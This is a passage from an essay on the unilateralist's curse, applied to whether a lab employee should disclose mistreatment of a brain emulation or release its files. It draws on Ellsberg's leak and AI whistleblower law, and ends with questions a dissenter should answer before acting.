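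That demand is fair, and opponents of releasing a mouse emulation can meet it by pointing out that the copies may suffer and that nobody can recall them. Hornbein's examples of good unilateral action are less convincing. Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman defied people who did not share their goals, so the model of the curse does not apply to them. A commenter on the post makes the same objection about Galileo. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false, is famous for not setting off a response. Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, shared a goal with the colleagues who rejected the idea, but a hospital could try handwashing and stop if it did no good.

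Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember unilateral successes better than failures, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more spectacular. They add that humanity may have been lucky. According to the 2013 version, that luck could have held over so many centuries because the gambles were connected. Many people in effect made the same bet on science and innovation, and winning that bet does not prove it was wise to make.

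In their last reply, Bostrom and colleagues concede that scholars of the past may have deferred too much to authority, in which case the curse helped by counteracting that deference. If people still defer too much, removing only the curse could make matters worse. They suspect that this bias has weakened in science, where people now win prizes for being original and first.

The five-lab model can show how strong such a bias would have to be. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and every lab underestimates its value by the same amount, measured in units of a lab's typical error.

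| Shared bias against acting | Harmful action happens if any lab can act | Good action happens if any lab can act | Good action happens under majority vote | Average value if any lab can act | Average value under majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 99.99% | 97% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 11% | 97% | 50% | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 58% | 3% | 0.29 | 0.02 |

The two methods do equally well when the bias is about 0.6. Above that, the labs do better if each acts on its own judgement. Labs that could correct the bias and then vote would do better still, at 0.47. Unilateral action is therefore easiest to defend when a group has a strong shared bias that it cannot or will not correct.

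An emulation lab's biases probably differ between decisions. Pride in its work and the hope of recognition push it towards releasing the emulation, while pride and self-interest discourage it from telling the public that it has mistreated the emulation.

### Where institutions would catch the mistake

Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society has no safeguards, and expects existing institutions to contain much of the damage elsewhere. Many cities could afford to start a geoengineering project, but it seems unlikely that any would against the wishes of the rest of the world, because countries have learned to negotiate over such things. Armstrong connects this to Edmund Burke's idea that traditions and institutions hold collective wisdom about what goes wrong. Courts, markets and universities can also make use of people's biases by setting them against each other.

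This protection fails where institutions have no experience of the danger. In one of Armstrong's examples, flu researchers defended risky experiments with reviews designed for ordinary science. In another, leaded petrol was introduced in the 1920s, when governments were poorly equipped to control pollution. Nobody was likely to stop its designer later, so the designer should have taken much more care at the start.

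Releasing a mouse or human emulation falls on the same side of this line as leaded petrol. Legislators wrote the rules on animal experiments for living animals, and no inspector could find every copy of an emulation. Armstrong thinks small companies need to worry less than large ones, because regulators can more easily act against their products afterwards. This reasoning doesn't apply to a small emulation lab, because other people would copy and spread its files.

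An accusation of mistreatment would face many more checks. The lab would deny the accusation if it could, journalists would look for other witnesses, and rival scientists would examine the data. They may be slow or unfair, but they have long experience with false accusations and almost none with stray emulations.

### When the holders profit from secrecy

Another objection is that conformity helps people who already have power. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues imagine a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by leaving. Society is better off if each boss leaves as soon as that seems best, regardless of what the others think. If the bosses followed the rule that makes honest scientists cooperate, the cartel would last longer.

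Emulation labs are a self-selected group. They chose to build emulations and have spent a great deal on them, and secrecy may protect them from competitors and from new welfare rules. Suppose that telling the public how five labs treat their emulations would do one unit of good, but each lab expects to lose two units. If each lab gives its own loss the same weight as the public good, it will behave as if it had a bias of 2 in the table. A majority will then approve disclosure only 3% of the time, because the votes mostly reflect the labs' interests.

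Bostrom and colleagues reply that the group of voters, real or imagined, could include outsiders. That helps in principle, but outsiders cannot vote on facts the labs have kept from them, and a dissenter who imagines how they would vote can easily assume they would agree.

The objection also supports disclosure much better than release. Hiding an emulation's treatment mainly protects the lab, while keeping its files private also protects the emulation from strangers. Release would also not necessarily take power from the powerful, since only organisations with large data centres could run a human emulation at first.

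### What Ellsberg leaked and what he kept back

Bostrom and colleagues' hardest historical case is Daniel Ellsberg, an American defence analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The history ran to 47 volumes, and the Defense Department made only fifteen copies (Kobrick 2019, *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts*). It showed that successive governments had misled the public about the war. Most people with access presumably thought that leaking it would do harm, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet.

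He had reasons to distrust that vote. The commenter on Hornbein's post points out that many of those who stayed silent had taken part in what the papers revealed. Kobrick reports that by 1970 most Americans thought military involvement in Vietnam had been a mistake, so a wider vote might have gone the other way.

Before going to the newspapers, Ellsberg urged Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, to read the study, and gave parts of it to members of Congress who opposed the war. He recalls in *Pentagon Papers* that he began giving it to Senator William Fulbright in November 1969, but that Fulbright feared reprisals and did not make it public. Ellsberg did not take it to *The New York Times* until March 1971. When a court stopped the *Times* from publishing, he gave copies to other papers, nineteen in all. The Supreme Court then ruled six to three that the government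 had not justified the ban.

According to the National Security Archive, Ellsberg withheld the four volumes on peace negotiations because he feared that the Nixon administration would use their release as an excuse to end the talks. He therefore released the evidence of deception without the material he thought most dangerous. John Prados, an analyst at the Archive, reviewed the government's claims that the study would cause irreparable damage and found them weak. The part Ellsberg published did little of the harm that officials predicted.

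The good outcome also owed something to luck. President Nixon's staff responded to the leak by burgling the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist, which helped to end a prosecution that could have put Ellsberg in prison for 115 years. Kobrick traces the Watergate scandal and Nixon's resignation back to the leak and Nixon's reaction to it. Ellsberg could not have foreseen these events, so they should not count in favour of his decision, but his patience and his choice of what to withhold should.

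### Evidence of mistreatment and the emulation itself

Suppose an employee at a lab with a mouse emulation learns from the logs that colleagues have run the same experiment thousands of times, and that each run produces activity that accompanies severe pain in a living mouse. Managers say that the emulation feels nothing. The other labs know of the employee's complaint and favour silence, because a scandal could lead to restrictions on all of them.

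The employee could take evidence to a reviewer, publish it, or put the emulation online.

| | Evidence to an outside reviewer | Evidence to the public | The runnable emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible benefit | an inspection, and an end to the experiments | pressure on every lab, and new rules | anyone can test the emulation |
| If the employee is wrong | the reviewer can drop the case | the lab can answer, but its reputation may suffer | nobody can recall the copies |
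| Main danger | the reviewer does nothing, or the lab finds out | the evidence exposes methods or attracts thieves | strangers run and mistreat copies |

Releasing the emulation would not rescue it, because the original would stay on the lab's computers while copies ran elsewhere. If the employee is right that it can suffer, the copies could become victims too, and if the employee is wrong, there was no mistreatment to expose. Outsiders could check the claim after a release, but so could a reviewer with access to the lab's machines.

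Whoever discloses also needs to edit the evidence. Test results, dates and the instructions for the experiment could support the complaint without revealing the wiring or the fitted parameters. With a human emulation, even the logs might contain the scanned person's memories.

The case for copying the files would be strongest if a lab were about to delete the only copy of an emulated person who wanted to go on existing. Even then, the employee could give a copy to a court or another trusted custodian instead of releasing it publicly. This might be a crime, and adding another holder is a real risk, but it would not give everyone on the internet the ability to run the person.

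### What the silence of colleagues means

The employee should still ask why nobody else has complained. If nine equally well-informed colleagues saw no problem, the employee has probably misread the logs, but their silence is much weaker evidence of a mistake if they are afraid to complain.

Suppose the initial probability of mistreatment is 50%, and each of ten employees independently receives evidence that is right 75% of the time. One employee's evidence indicates mistreatment, and the other nine employees say nothing. If everyone with such evidence would speak up, the probability of mistreatment is less than one in 6,000. If one in five would speak up, it is 52%. If one in twenty would, it is 70%, close to the 75% that the employee's own evidence supports. The other labs' preference for silence is even weaker evidence if they have never seen the logs, though their views on the dangers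 of releasing the files deserve full weight.

Employees have reason to be afraid of disclosing. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a promise never to criticise the company. Ordinary American whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, so they did not help AI employees worried about risks that were still legal. An employee who reports cruelty to an emulation may also be unprotected, since it is doubtful that any law forbids such cruelty.

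Newer laws on AI would probably not help either. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, and an emulation lab might never train one. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that the law expressly protects staff who work on risk assessment, safety management or incident response. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) gives the law's threshold for catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, so the suffering of mice would not count, however many were involved.

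Congress was still considering a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the summer of 2026. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the bill could leave out contract evaluators, who might include an outside expert testing an emulation for distress. An employee should therefore get independent legal advice before copying any logs.

Colleagues who share the concern could act together without exposing themselves one at a time. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) analyses an agreement under which people sign a statement in private, and an administrator publishes it with their names only if enough of them sign. Applying the model to collective whistleblowing, Cashman finds that such an agreement can turn a few people who would speak anyway into a larger group. The agreement needs a committed core, a threshold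 that the group can realistically reach, and an administrator whom everyone trusts, because an employer could set up a false agreement to collect names.

Cashman designed the agreement to protect signers from retaliation, but it could also reduce mistakes. Suppose ten employees each judge a disclosure as accurately as a lab in the model judges a release. If the disclosure would do one unit of harm, there is an 82% chance that at least one employee favours it, but only a 20% chance that at least three do. If it would do one unit of good, three employees would almost always be willing to sign, provided the agreement removed their fear of retaliation. Colleagues who have discussed the logs would make some of the same errors, so the actual protection against mistakes would be weaker.

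### Questions to answer before acting

A dissenter who cannot answer the following questions is not ready to act. The last question applies only to someone who wants to release the emulation.

- What is the least that would solve the problem? If one reviewer with access to the logs could stop the experiments, the public does not need the logs.
- Why do the others disagree, in their own words? A dissenter who has asked may learn of a test that explains the worrying activity. If asking would be dangerous, that is a reason to give silence less weight.
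- How many separate opinions does the majority represent? As another commenter on Hornbein's post argues, a large group that takes its view from one guru should not count as many independent judges. Four labs that rely on one theory of consciousness are little better than one.
- Who gains from silence, and who gains from breaking it? A lab may want to avoid regulation, but a dissenter may want revenge, fame or a job with a competitor.
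- Who could correct the mistake if the dissenter is wrong, and what would remain of the harm by then?
- Who would pay for the mistake? Ellsberg risked his own freedom, while someone who releases an emulation mostly risks the welfare of its copies.
- What will happen to the emulation on the day after disclosure? The lab might delete it to destroy the evidence, so a reviewer may need to secure the computers before the story breaks.
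- Which authorised routes has the dissenter tried, and how long is it reasonable to wait? Ellsberg spent more than a year on officials and senators, but an emulation that runs faster than a living brain could go through many years of pain in that time.
- What would release achieve that an inspection, a published report or a copy in a court's custody could not?
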